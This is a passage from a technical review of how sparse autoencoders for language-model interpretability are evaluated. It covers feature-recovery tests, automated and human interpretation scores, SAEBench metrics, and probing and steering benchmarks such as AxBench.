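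Their main correction is to subtract the dominant direction from the activations, train the SAE on the remainder, and add the direction back before passing the reconstruction to the language model. In the affected models, the share of top latents with a match rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Reconstruction of the remaining variance improved in every model, by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B but by less than 5% in the others.

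For an existing SAE, Delisle and Tan suggest a simpler correction: excluding latents that partly align with the dominant direction from the importance ranking. This removes at most 4% of the latents and makes the ranking about as reproducible. It doesn't correct explained variance, but a researcher can calculate that separately for the part of the activation outside the dominant direction.

The corrected ranking also seems more useful in practice, at least for some models. Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model's choice between "is" and "are" by changing five of its top 50 latents. They never succeeded in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B with the original ranking, but succeeded 7%, 38% and 2% of the time, respectively, with the SAEs trained on the remainder.

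Even after the correction, only 44% to 68% of latents across the whole dictionary have a match in another run, and sparse probing results hardly change. A reproducible latent could still be a merged one, since absorption would tend to happen in every run.

### A test with 3,200 known features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested how well explained variance tracks feature recovery. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions to serve as the true features. This gave 32 features per dimension, similar to the ratio of latents to dimensions in many real SAEs, whereas earlier synthetic tests had mostly used about two. Each synthetic activation was a sum of about 20 of these features, at varying strengths.

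They trained TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs, each with the correct number of latents (3,200) and the correct target L0 (20). BatchTopK keeps an average of 20 latents per input across a batch, so some inputs get more than others.

In one version of the test, all features were equally common. In the other, their frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million inputs to 6 in 100, which is closer to what researchers see in real models:

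| Type of SAE | Explained variance, varied frequencies | Features recovered, varied frequencies | Features recovered, equal frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | about 0.71 | 43% | 99.9% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | about 0.71 | 7–9% | almost none |

With equal frequencies, the three weaker types still explained about 67% of the variance. Yet for BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Those SAEs found directions that helped approximate the data but were almost never the ones that generated it.

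When features varied in frequency, the SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most common ones. This need not hurt the score much, because the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%. TopK could therefore miss more than half of the features with almost no loss in reconstruction. Its explained variance must have fallen short of 1 mostly for other reasons, such as TopK choosing the wrong latents or strengths on a given input.

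Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on the number of active features for each input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. This is plausible, but they didn't test it separately. They also think the advantage is specific to the synthetic data, because TopK did not stand out on real activations when they compared trained SAEs with partly random ones.

### Is the test too hard?

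The test is close to the limit of what any method can do. In compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, a common rule of thumb is that finding k active features out of m takes about k × ln(m/k) dimensions, times some constant. Here that is 20 × ln(160), or about 101 before the constant, and the data have 100 dimensions. Even someone who knew all 3,200 directions might struggle to work out which 20 were active, and an SAE's simple encoder would probably do worse.

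Real models may have more dimensions to spare. In the same paper, Korznikov and colleagues train SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions. At an L0 of 160, the rule gives about 980 dimensions, less than half of those available. This assumes that the true number of features and the number active at once match the SAE's settings, which nobody knows. Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic test would only be harder, because real features are correlated. They are probably right about correlation, but a more realistic number of dimensions could make the test easier.

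However, the equal-frequency result is hard to dismiss on these grounds. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features from the same data, so the directions could be learned, and the other three types still failed. With varied frequencies, no SAE came close to full recovery. Some of the rarest features may have been impossible to learn, so those percentages are less informative about SAEs in general.

One could also object that 71% is not a good reconstruction, since the true dictionary, with the right strengths, would reconstruct these activations almost perfectly. Peng and colleagues' theorem applies only to SAEs whose error is close to the best possible, so the result doesn't contradict it. But nobody knows the best possible error on a real language model. Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs explain 85% of the variance in Gemma 2 2B, and we can't tell from that number whether they are near the limit.

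Explained variance may still help researchers compare SAEs on the same data. When Korznikov and colleagues ran the four types on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with correlated features, the ones that reconstructed better nearly always matched the true features better. But in their own test with varied frequencies, TopK recovered roughly five times as many features as any of the others, even though all four had about the same explained variance.

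## People and language models judging latents

Researchers also judge an SAE by whether a person or language model can tell what makes its latents fire. At first, people did the judging. In Bricken et al. (2023), for example, one team member scored latents and neurons without knowing which were which. But a large SAE has millions of latents, so language models now do most of the judging, and researchers use human ratings mainly to check the models' judgments.

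### The automated interpretation score

OpenAI researchers devised the standard procedure in 2023 to explain single neurons. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a version for SAEs that has three steps:

1. Collect examples. The network and the SAE process a large sample of text (10 million tokens in this case), and a program records where each latent fires and how strongly.
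2. Write a description. A language model reads passages in which the latent fires, with the relevant tokens marked, and describes what they have in common. Paulo and colleagues showed Llama 3.1 70B 40 short passages per latent, and estimated the cost at $200 for a million latents.
3. Predict. A language model acting as judge gets the description and some new passages, and predicts where the latent fires.

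The automated interpretation score measures how good these predictions are. In the original version, called simulation, the judge estimates how strongly the latent fires on every token, and the score is the correlation between these estimates and the real strengths. In detection, the judge only decides whether the latent fires anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, the judge decides whether the marked tokens in a passage are the ones where the latent fires.

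SAEBench uses a form of detection. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, write its score as the share of correct answers:

score = (1/M) × Σₘ 1(ŷₘ = yₘ)

Here M is the number of passages, yₘ is 1 if the latent fires in passage m and 0 if it doesn't, and ŷₘ is the judge's prediction. If the latent fires in half the passages, guessing gives a score of about 0.5.

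### How a vague description can score 99%

Suppose a latent fires only on discussions of chess openings. Out of a million passages, it fires in 100, while 20,000 are about games or sport. The describing model describes the latent as "games and sport". The judge then gets ten passages in which the latent fires and ten random ones in which it doesn't.

All ten chess passages fit the broad description, so the judge gets them right. Each of the ten random passages has about a 2% chance of being about games or sport, so the judge makes 0.2 mistakes on average, for an expected score of 19.8 out of 20, or 99%. The correct description, "chess openings", would score 100%, and a test with 20 passages can hardly distinguish the two. Yet the latent fires in only one in 200 of the passages that fit the broad description.

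The score is high because the random passages are too easy for the judge. If the ten passages where the latent doesn't fire were about football, poker and chess endgames, the judge would get them all wrong and the score would drop to 50%.

Something similar seems to happen in practice. *FADE* (Puri, Jain et al., 2025) examined descriptions of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that another team had produced with a model trained to do well on simulation. It compared all the sampled neurons with the 10% that had the highest simulation scores. The top 10% did only marginally better on two other measures of how well a description fits, and worse on purity, which measures whether strong firing occurs only when the described concept is present.

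Testing on random passages can also miss a latent's second meaning. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a latent that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about one token in 10,000. A random test set will probably contain neither, in which case a judge given the description "Socrates" predicts that the latent never fires and gets a perfect score. To avoid this, most tests include passages in which the latent fires, but if these all come from its strongest firings, they may still show only one of the two meanings.

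### Poor latents, poor descriptions and poor judges

A bad score can come from a poor description rather than a bad latent. To separate these causes, Puri and colleagues measure several things, including whether new text written from the description makes the latent or neuron fire. One unit they examine responds strongly to the word "each" but also to many unrelated words. No short description would fit it, so the fault is in the unit. Another responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its description is just "belt". Text about leather belts wouldn't make it fire, but a better description would solve the problem.

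A wrong description can also look convincing. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to replicate Anthropic's published SAE results using public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. One latent had the automatic description "references to coffee", but it fired on the token "coff", so it also fired on "coffin". When they suppressed it and asked the model to continue a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, the model avoided "coffin" and used words such as "casket".

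This latent looks consistent, since its firing and its effect both involve the same piece of a word. The error is probably in the description. Coffee is a much more common subject than coffins, so a sample of passages could easily contain only passages about coffee. The test passages would have the same bias, so the wrong description could get a high score.

Another latent, described as "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences", also fired on "exposure" in a passage about photography. The cause is less clear here. Ronge and colleagues suggest that the latent may combine several concepts, or that the description may be wrong.

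They also found well-behaved latents. One in an earlier layer, described as "mentions of coffee and related terms", fired on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. When they strengthened it, the model's stated favourite drink changed from a margarita to coffee. They chose their examples by hand, so the examples don't show how common the failures are.

Even with a good describing model, the quality of a description depends on which examples the model is shown. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based only on the strongest firings were often concise and specific but missed much of what else made the latent fire. Sampling examples across all strengths covered more but sometimes gave descriptions too broad to be useful.

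In the chess example, the passages on which the latent fires most strongly might all be about one opening, the Sicilian Defence. A description that names only this opening would score 100% if the firing passages in the test were also among the strongest. The same description of the same latent would score (3 + 10)/20, or 65%, if only three of the ten firing passages mentioned the opening.

Finally, the judge may be too weak. Puri and colleagues had several models rate how clearly a concept appeared in a passage, then compared their ratings with GPT-4o's. GPT-4o mini, which many researchers use for this work, agreed on 79% of the passages GPT-4o rated as clear cases, but on only 45% of the partial ones. The small Llama-3.2-1B gave a usable answer 9% of the time. These models are from 2024, and current judges are probably better. Agreement with GPT-4o, the reference here, also doesn't guarantee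 that a rating is correct.

### An intruder test for latents

In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) judge latents without using descriptions of them. They count a latent as interpretable if a person can tell passages in which it fires from other passages, even if they can't put the pattern into words.

Their test adapts the word intrusion task from topic modelling. A judge sees five passages of 32 tokens each. The latent being tested fires in four, and the judge has to find the intruder, which activates other latents but not this one. Marks show which tokens make the latent fire, and the intruder has marks on random tokens so that it looks the same. A judge guessing at random would be right 20% of the time.

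Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 105 latents from SAEs trained on the small language model SmolLM2 135M. They found the intruder 64% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the passages came from the strongest tenth of a latent's firings. About a third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%.

The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the same task, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human scores. A weaker judge can make the latents look much worse. Llama 3.1 8B found only 27% of the intruders, and its scores had a correlation of 0.52 with the human scores.

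The human scores are less reliable than the 2009 word intrusion results, which came from eight workers per topic. The judges here were the two researchers who designed the test, and they saw only 10 to 20 sets of passages per latent. With 15 sets, the measured accuracy for a latent whose true accuracy is 64% will typically be off by about 12 percentage points. The two judges agreed well, with a correlation of 0.87, but on only 40 latents with three to five sets each.

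Paulo and Belrose also compared automated scores with the human scores. The correlation was 0.77 for fuzzing and 0.75 for a language model doing the intruder test, but only 0.48 for detection. Detection's use of written descriptions can't fully explain its weak result, because fuzzing uses them too. Fuzzing and the intruder test both show the judge marked tokens, which may explain why they agree. SAEBench's score is a form of detection, which agreed least with the human scores.

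A fast alternative replaces the judge with a small model that measures how similar passages are. After Paulo and Belrose trained this model on similar examples, its scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the human scores. Without that training, the correlation was 0.42 in a version of the comparison with 112 latents.

In the intruder test, all four firing passages in a set come from the same tenth of the latent's range of strengths. A latent that fired strongly on Socrates and weakly on Los Angeles could therefore pass every time, because the judge would never see both meanings together.

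A second experiment partly covers this. The latent fires in all five passages, but at a different strength in one. If each latent stood for a single property that is either present or absent, a judge could only guess which passage was different. When one very weak example was placed among four of the strongest, Llama 3.1 70B found it 51% of the time. Strong and weak firings therefore often look different, which is another reason not to describe a latent from its strongest examples alone. This doesn't necessarily mean that the latent mixes concepts, since some properties come in degrees.

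Other researchers have started to use the test outside language. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies it to a model that predicts the structures of biological molecules. Of 141 latents, 61 beat chance at the 5% significance level, and about seven would be expected to do so by luck alone. A latent that beats chance may still be hard to interpret, and the paper requires an accuracy of at least 50%.

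### Better reconstruction, less readable latents

Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) compared reconstruction and interpretability directly in *Tree SAE*. They trained TopK, Matryoshka, matching-pursuit and Tree SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 small, each with about 24,000 latents and an L0 of roughly 32 to 80. The Tree SAE, their own design, arranges latents in a hierarchy, where a specific latent can fire only if the more general one above it does. A matching-pursuit SAE chooses its latents one at a time, each to fit the part of the activation that the earlier ones left over.

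The matching-pursuit SAE had the best reconstruction, measured by both explained variance and effect on the network's loss. But its automated interpretation scores were lower than those of the other designs, and fell further as more latents were active. It also did worse than TopK on absorption. One possible reason is that a latent chosen late responds to whatever the earlier latents failed to reconstruct, which may not correspond to anything a reader could notice in the text.

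This resembles the 2009 result for topic models, but it doesn't show that better reconstruction generally makes latents harder to interpret. The Tree SAE reconstructed activations better than the TopK and Matryoshka SAEs, and its interpretation scores matched those of the Matryoshka SAE. A researcher who chose among these designs by reconstruction alone would pick the least readable one, though the design ranked second by reconstruction would be a good choice.

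The comparison covers one layer of one small model, and the scores come from 200 random latents per SAE. The sparsity levels also don't match exactly, because Cao and colleagues could set only a maximum number of active latents for matching pursuit.

Small differences in such comparisons need particular caution. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) varied the text, the random draw of examples, the describing model and the wording of descriptions. Together, these choices affected the scores more than the design of the SAE did. Averages over many latents were fairly stable, which is some reassurance about the Tree SAE result, but the scores of individual latents were not. The ten best latents in one random draw often overlapped with the ten best in another only about as much as chance would predict.

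### The latents that matter most

An average interpretation score counts every latent equally, even though some contribute much more to the reconstruction than others. Zhang and Wang therefore measure a latent's dominance, its share of the total strength on an input:

dominance of latent i = fᵢ / (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

If three latents fire at strengths 6, 3 and 1, their dominances are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Zhang and Wang evaluated SAEs with 4,000 to 128,000 latents each. In these SAEs, the ten latents that fired most often typically made up 7.8% of the total strength.

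This measure is part of their atomic interpretable unit framework, which sets out what a dictionary needs if people are to use its entries as basic units of explanation. It has five requirements:

- Each latent stands for one concept.
- No two latents stand for the same concept.
- The dictionary covers all the concepts.
- Every latent fires on some inputs.
- Only a few latents fire on any one input.

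In this framework, reconstruction is evidence only of coverage, and L0 measures the last requirement. An SAE could do well on both even if its latents mixed or duplicated concepts.

To look for mixed latents, Zhang and Wang give a judge a description of a latent and three passages on which it fires at low, medium and high strength. The judge has to order the passages by strength, and a random guess would be right one time in six. Across more than 600 SAEs, they compared the most dominant quarter of the latents with the rest. The judge was right 61.8% of the time for the dominant latents and 64.1% for the others.

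This gap is small and appeared in only about two thirds of the SAEs. It was largest for BatchTopK and TopK SAEs, at five to six percentage points, and absent for Gated and JumpReLU SAEs. It isn't direct evidence that a latent mixes meanings, since a latent with one function that is hard to describe would also score badly. Latents that track a token's position in the text are a likely example. But Zhang and Wang found a similar gap in synthetic data, where they knew the concepts and needed no judge, so at least part of the gap probably comes from latents that mix meanings.

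The evidence is clearer that dominant latents have more duplicates. Zhang and Wang counted two latents as duplicates if their directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7. In the typical SAE, a latent in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many duplicates as the average active latent.

Some duplicate latents split one direction between different contexts, which Zhang and Wang call sharding. In an SAE for the small model Pythia-160M, one latent fires on "the" and another on words such as "their" and "whose". They fired 316 and 57 times in a sample of text, but only seven times together. Zhang and Wang added each latent's direction separately to activations where neither latent was firing, and each made "aim" more likely to be the next word by about the same amount.

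A judge who looked at these two latents separately would probably give both a good score, because each has a clear pattern. Interpretation scores and intruder tests measure one latent at a time, so they can't show that two latents have nearly the same effect. Reconstruction and L0 don't show this either, because usually only one of the two fires at a time.

### Whether the network uses what a latent describes

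Ronge and colleagues adopt a definition in which part of a model represents a concept if it meets two conditions. It must activate when the concept is present in the input, and changing it must change the role the concept plays in the output. Interpretation scores and intruder tests address only the first condition. A latent's strength depends only on the activation at one layer, so deleting all the later layers of the network would leave every latent's score unchanged.

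The latent for "primary" showed that a description based on when a latent fires can mislead about its effects. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a latent in Gemma 2 2B that fired most strongly on statements in which an AI points out that it is only an AI. Steering the model away from this latent's direction removed such statements, but the model also began to speak as "we", as if it belonged to a group, which no one would have predicted from the description.

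Conversely, a latent can have a clear effect on the model's output but an unremarkable detection score. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words related to reputation. The passages that activate it have no simple pattern, and it scored only 0.6, so someone who kept only high-scoring latents would have discarded it.

Heap et al. (2026), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, conclude that even high average scores don't guarantee that an SAE has recovered anything the network learned and uses. Across 90 SAEs, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of only about 0.30 between these scores and how well an SAE works for steering.

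## Downstream tasks as a test of dictionaries

An SAE can reconstruct activations well and have latents that are easy to describe, yet still be of little practical use. Researchers have therefore also tested SAEs on downstream tasks, as Chang and colleagues recommended for topic models in 2009. These tests revealed differences between SAE designs that reconstruction metrics had not shown. But simpler methods did better than SAEs on many of the tasks, and researchers disagree about whether the SAEs or the choice of tasks explains this.

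### Why researchers turned to tasks

Downstream tasks are useful tests because researchers can check the results without knowing the network's true features. For example, they can measure how accurately a classifier recognizes harmful requests. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues argue in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) that reconstruction error is easy to optimize but doesn't necessarily reflect how well anyone understands the network. In their view, if SAEs improve understanding, they should also improve performance on some real task where success is hard to fake.

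Researchers can compare SAEs with each other on downstream tasks to help them choose a design. They can also compare SAEs with other methods to find out whether they need an SAE at all, since even the best one may do worse than a method that takes a few minutes to set up.

### SAEBench and its eight metrics

SAEBench mainly compares SAEs with each other. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs for it, in seven designs and three sizes (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents). The SAEs reconstruct activations from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B or the much smaller Pythia-160M.

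Three of the eight metrics are loss recovered, the automated interpretation score and a measure of absorption. A fourth, unlearning, tests whether forcing certain latents to negative values makes the model fail questions about dangerous biology while it still gets more than 99% of a set of unrelated questions right.

Sparse probing tests whether a few latents are enough to recognize a known concept. For example, a single latent that fires on praise might separate positive product reviews from negative ones. The method finds the k latents whose average strength differs most between texts with and without the concept, then trains a simple classifier on those latents alone. Karvonen and colleagues focus on k = 1.

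Spurious correlation removal (SCR) tests whether removing a few latents can stop a classifier from relying on the wrong concept. For example, a classifier that has seen only male professors and female nurses will partly judge a person's profession by their gender. The program removes the latents most closely tied to gender, often 20 of them, and tests the classifier on a balanced set of people:

SCR = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an ideal classifier − accuracy before)

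The ideal classifier is one trained directly on profession. If removal raises accuracy from 60% to 74% and the ideal classifier gets 95%, the score is 14/35, or 0.4.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) tests whether different concepts have separate latents. For example, removing the latents for "nurse" should make it harder to recognize nurses but not lawyers or painters:

TPP = average drop in accuracy for the targeted concept − average drop for the other concepts

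If recognition of nurses falls from 95% to 70% and recognition of the other professions falls by 3 points on average, "nurse" contributes 22 points (25 − 3).

RAVEL tests whether changing latents can alter one fact in the model and leave related facts alone. For example, the model should say that Paris is in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. The evaluation learns which latents to copy from "Tokyo" to "Paris", then has the model complete sentences about Paris. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how well the other facts are preserved. A score of 0.5 doesn't indicate partial success, since an intervention that did nothing would presumably score about the same by preserving all the other facts.

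SCR and TPP have serious weaknesses as measurements, but the idea behind them is sensible. Removing latents is a demanding test because a concept disappears only if the program has found every latent that carries it. Strengthening one latent, by contrast, can change a model's behaviour even when the concept is spread over many.

### Matryoshka SAEs

One design stood out. A Matryoshka SAE, whose nested groups of latents must each reconstruct the activation, minimizes the sum of their errors:

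L = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₙ‖²

Here x̂₁ uses only the smallest group of latents, x̂₂ uses a larger group that includes the smallest, and x̂ₙ uses them all.

The earlier example of absorption shows why this helps. On the word "short", the activation was p + c, and an ordinary SAE used one merged latent for it while the latent for p ("starts with S") did not fire. Suppose the smallest group contains the latent for p but not the merged one. If the latent for p does not fire, the smallest group reconstructs nothing and its squared error is 2, compared with 1 if it fires. The objective therefore favors having the latent for p fire on "short" too, and a latent in a larger group can add c.

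Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct slightly worse, because their small groups have to be useful by themselves. At an L0 below 100, they ranked fifth of the seven designs on the plot of loss recovered against sparsity. Yet within the usual range of L0 they were best or nearly best on five of the eight metrics: absorption, SCR, TPP, RAVEL and sparse probing. A researcher who chose by reconstruction would have passed over this design, even though it led by 30% to 40% on SCR and absorption.

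The advantage of Matryoshka SAEs grew with dictionary size. As the other designs went from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, their reconstruction and interpretation scores generally improved, but absorption got worse and SCR mostly fell. Someone who looked only at reconstruction and interpretation scores would have thought the larger SAEs were better. For Matryoshka SAEs, SCR generally rose and absorption got only slightly worse. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that larger SAEs of the other kinds split a concept over more latents, so that no small set captures it. Removing too few latents doesn't seem to explain the decline in SCR, because it persisted when they removed more.

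Matryoshka SAEs were often no better than the others at an L0 above 200, and their lead on SCR did not appear in Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model represents the tested concepts only weakly. In Chanin and colleagues' experiments, they also had more hedging, which none of the eight metrics directly measures.

The best settings also differ between tasks. Interpretation scores tend to be better at a low L0, while TPP and RAVEL scores are better above 400. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise and decline to combine the metrics into one score, because the weights would be arbitrary.

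A dictionary can also score well on a task because of a flaw. In the first release of SAEBench, in December 2024, the standard ReLU SAEs had unusually little absorption. After Karvonen and colleagues improved the training, ReLU SAEs had the most. They believe many latents in the earlier SAEs never fired and so couldn't absorb anything.

### 113 classification tasks

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler methods beat SAEs on several of their tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues studied this comparison in detail for probing, which trains a simple classifier (a probe) to recognize something from a network's activations. Researchers already use probes in practice, for example to detect unsafe behaviour.

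They collected 113 tasks with yes-or-no answers, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. Most of the work used activations from Gemma-2-9B at the last token of each text. The SAE probes used the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with five ordinary methods applied directly to the activations, including logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of the activation's entries and converts it into a probability.

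With enough SAEs and tasks, some SAE will beat the baselines on some task by luck, so a fair comparison can't involve picking winners after the fact. Kantamneni and colleagues instead imagined a practitioner who picks whichever method does best on validation data and then uses it on new data. They measured whether adding SAE probes to the practitioner's options improved the results on the new data. They call this the "quiver of arrows" test, where each method is an arrow.

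With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance would have fallen slightly. An extra option can lower performance if it scores best on the validation data by chance.

Kantamneni and colleagues found that, on average, SAE probes made no meaningful improvement in any of the poor-data settings they tried. These included training sets as small as two examples, classes as unbalanced as 5% to 95%, and labels of which up to half were wrong. SAEs might have been more useful in these settings because a probe limited to meaningful latents has fewer ways to overfit.

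They also did worse when the new data differed from the training data. One latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) The AUC was only 0.64 on French translations, because the latent never fired on the French phrase. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", didn't indicate this limitation.

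An earlier Anthropic study found that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones. That study used one dataset and took each latent's maximum over all the tokens in a text, instead of its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues also took the maximum, the share of tasks on which SAE probes did better rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But their ordinary probes still used only the last token. When they gave the ordinary probes a good way to combine tokens as well, that share fell to 8.7%.

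More than half of the apparent wins came from a weak baseline. The team had made a similar mistake before. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels describe their results as "substantially more negative" than those they had posted a few months earlier.

Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, most of them developed to improve reconstruction at a given sparsity. Newer designs did slightly better at probing, but the trend was not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for performance on useful tasks. Sparse probing also separated designs poorly in SAEBench, so part of the problem may be that the test is too noisy to detect modest progress.

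### Google DeepMind's change of direction

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similar results in 2025. They reasoned that if SAEs will eventually help with ambitious goals, such as detecting deception, SAEs should already make something possible that wasn't before. They chose to test detection of harmful intent in users' requests. The test used new jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety training), so a probe had to generalize beyond its training examples.

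The SAE probes did worse than ordinary linear probes, which took little compute and worked very well. The team announced that it would give less priority to fundamental SAE research, citing this result, other groups' failures in probing, steering and unlearning, and the known defects of SAEs. The successes it knew of were mostly in narrow settings, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text).

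Smith and colleagues saw the size of the gap as evidence that their SAEs had not found the concept they needed. They also acknowledged that the model may have no single concept of harmful intent. The SAE could then be working correctly, while the probe combines many smaller concepts into a useful direction.

Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher who also worked on SAEBench, objected that the experiment hardly tests SAEs. In his view, it tests whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few understandable concepts. If they don't, even a perfect SAE, with every concept in its own latent and nothing missing, might not produce probes that generalize better. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but a large one still counts against SAEs if people want to justify them by their usefulness.

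The result seems to be a good reason not to use SAEs to detect harmful intent, but weaker evidence about whether their latents match the network's features.

### Steering with AxBench

Probing only reads activations. Steering changes them, so it can test whether a latent's direction affects what the model writes. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, built a benchmark for both abilities, with 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma-2 models. To test steering, they gave the model an ordinary instruction and tried to make it work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answer. A language model then rated the answer from 0 to 2 on three things: whether it contained the concept (C), followed the instruction (I) and was fluent (F). The overall score is their harmonic mean:

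steering score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

An answer with ratings of 1, 2 and 2 scores 1.5. A zero on any rating makes the score zero, so a model that only repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" fails.

Asking the model to include the concept was the best way to steer it, and finetuning came next. SAEs did worse than even difference-in-means, a very simple method that takes the average activation on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and uses the result as the steering direction. Difference-in-means also beat SAEs at detecting concepts.

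Difference-in-means used labelled examples of each concept, which the SAE did not have. But these examples are no longer hard to get, since a language model can write them. Wu and colleagues used 72 positive examples per concept, which cost less than half a cent.

A bigger problem is that Wu and colleagues took the concepts from automatic descriptions of the SAE's own latents. Those descriptions are often wrong, so this choice can hurt the SAE even though it might seem to favour it. For example, a latent that fires on "coff" but is described as "references to coffee" would do badly at adding coffee to a poem, and the benchmark would count the description's error as a failure of the latent.

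Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the descriptions with topic tags, such as "baseball", that users had given their questions on eleven Stack Exchange forums. They looked for latents that fired mainly on posts with a particular tag, dropped those with little effect on the output, and kept up to 50 of the best matches per layer and forum. For several forums, steering with these latents scored about as well as LoRA, a form of finetuning that takes little compute, had in AxBench. Prompting still scored higher.

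This is a substantial improvement, and it suggests that bad descriptions caused much of the original failure. The comparison with LoRA is less convincing because Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench, where the concepts were different. Prompting did clearly better on the forum tags than on the AxBench concepts, perhaps because the tags are simpler, so LoRA might have scored higher on them too. Jørgensen and Hansen also chose concepts that the SAE already had good latents for, whereas someone who wants to steer a model usually starts with the concept.

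Their results on labels are probably more important than the ranking. When they looked only at whether the concept appeared in the answer, the gap between SAEs and prompting mostly closed. Leaving out the check on a latent's effect made only a modest difference. A latent that matches a human label well therefore often influences the output in the expected way, which is some evidence that the network uses it. They don't recommend the method for products, and describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model.

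### Does interpretability predict steering?

Wang and colleagues trained 90 SAEs with about 16,000 latents each, covering three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. For every SAE, they compared the automated interpretation score from SAEBench with the steering score from AxBench, averaged over 100 randomly chosen latents.

The rank correlation of about 0.30 is Kendall's τ, so for two SAEs picked at random, the one with the better interpretation score also steers better about 65% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for τ is 0.16 to 0.42. The correlation was strongest in the sparsest SAEs (0.54 at an L0 of 50) and disappeared at an L0 of 520 or more.

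Many latents hardly affect the output, and these might have blurred the relationship. Wang and colleagues therefore selected latents by how much strengthening them changes the model's confidence in its most likely next token:

Δ = −log p(top token after) + log p(top token before)

If the highest probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3, Δ is log 3, or about 1.1. They ranked latents by the size of this change in either direction, tried several groups and kept the group that steered best. The table compares this with no selection and with the method of Arad and colleagues, which looks for latents that promote the words one would expect:

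| Latents used | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by Arad and colleagues' method | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues report a 52.52% improvement over Arad and colleagues' method. That figure is the difference between the two methods' average gains over no selection, 127.6% and 75.1%. The improvement is about 30% when calculated from the scores in the table. All the scores are low on a scale that goes up to 2.

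After selection, the correlation between interpretability and steering score fell to 0.08 (confidence interval −0.06 to 0.22). An earlier version of the paper reported −0.07, but that was the correlation between interpretability and the percentage improvement from selection. Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability doesn't predict steering for the latents that steer best.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The interpretation score averages over the whole SAE, while the new steering score comes from a small selected group of its latents, which may be more or less readable than the rest. Keeping the best of several groups also adds noise to the steering scores, which alone would lower the correlation. The result does show that a developer can't use an SAE's average interpretation score to predict how well its best latents will steer. To tell whether readable latents steer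 worse, researchers would need to compare individual latents.

### The tasks are proxies too

Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that probing is itself a proxy metric, though they think it is a better one than reconstruction. They add that even a network's true features might help a probe only slightly.

One reason to expect this is that an SAE calculates its latents from the activation, so they can't contain any information about a concept that the activation lacks, and they usually lose some. Their only possible advantage is that the concept may be easier to learn from them. With enough labelled examples, a probe trained directly on the activations is the natural tool, and even a perfect dictionary could lose to it. A similar argument applies to prompting, since developers train language models to follow instructions.

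The choice of concepts also limits what the tasks can show. SCR, TPP, sparse probing and absorption all need labels, so they cover concepts such as professions, sentiment and first letters. An SAE with 65,000 latents could score well on these tasks even if most of the latents unrelated to those concepts were meaningless, or score badly even if most of them were excellent.

Failure on such tasks is therefore hard to interpret, but success would have been more informative. SAE probes would have been unlikely to beat good baselines consistently on 113 tasks unless the latents captured something real. Their failure to do so is mild evidence against current SAEs.

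### The case for discovery

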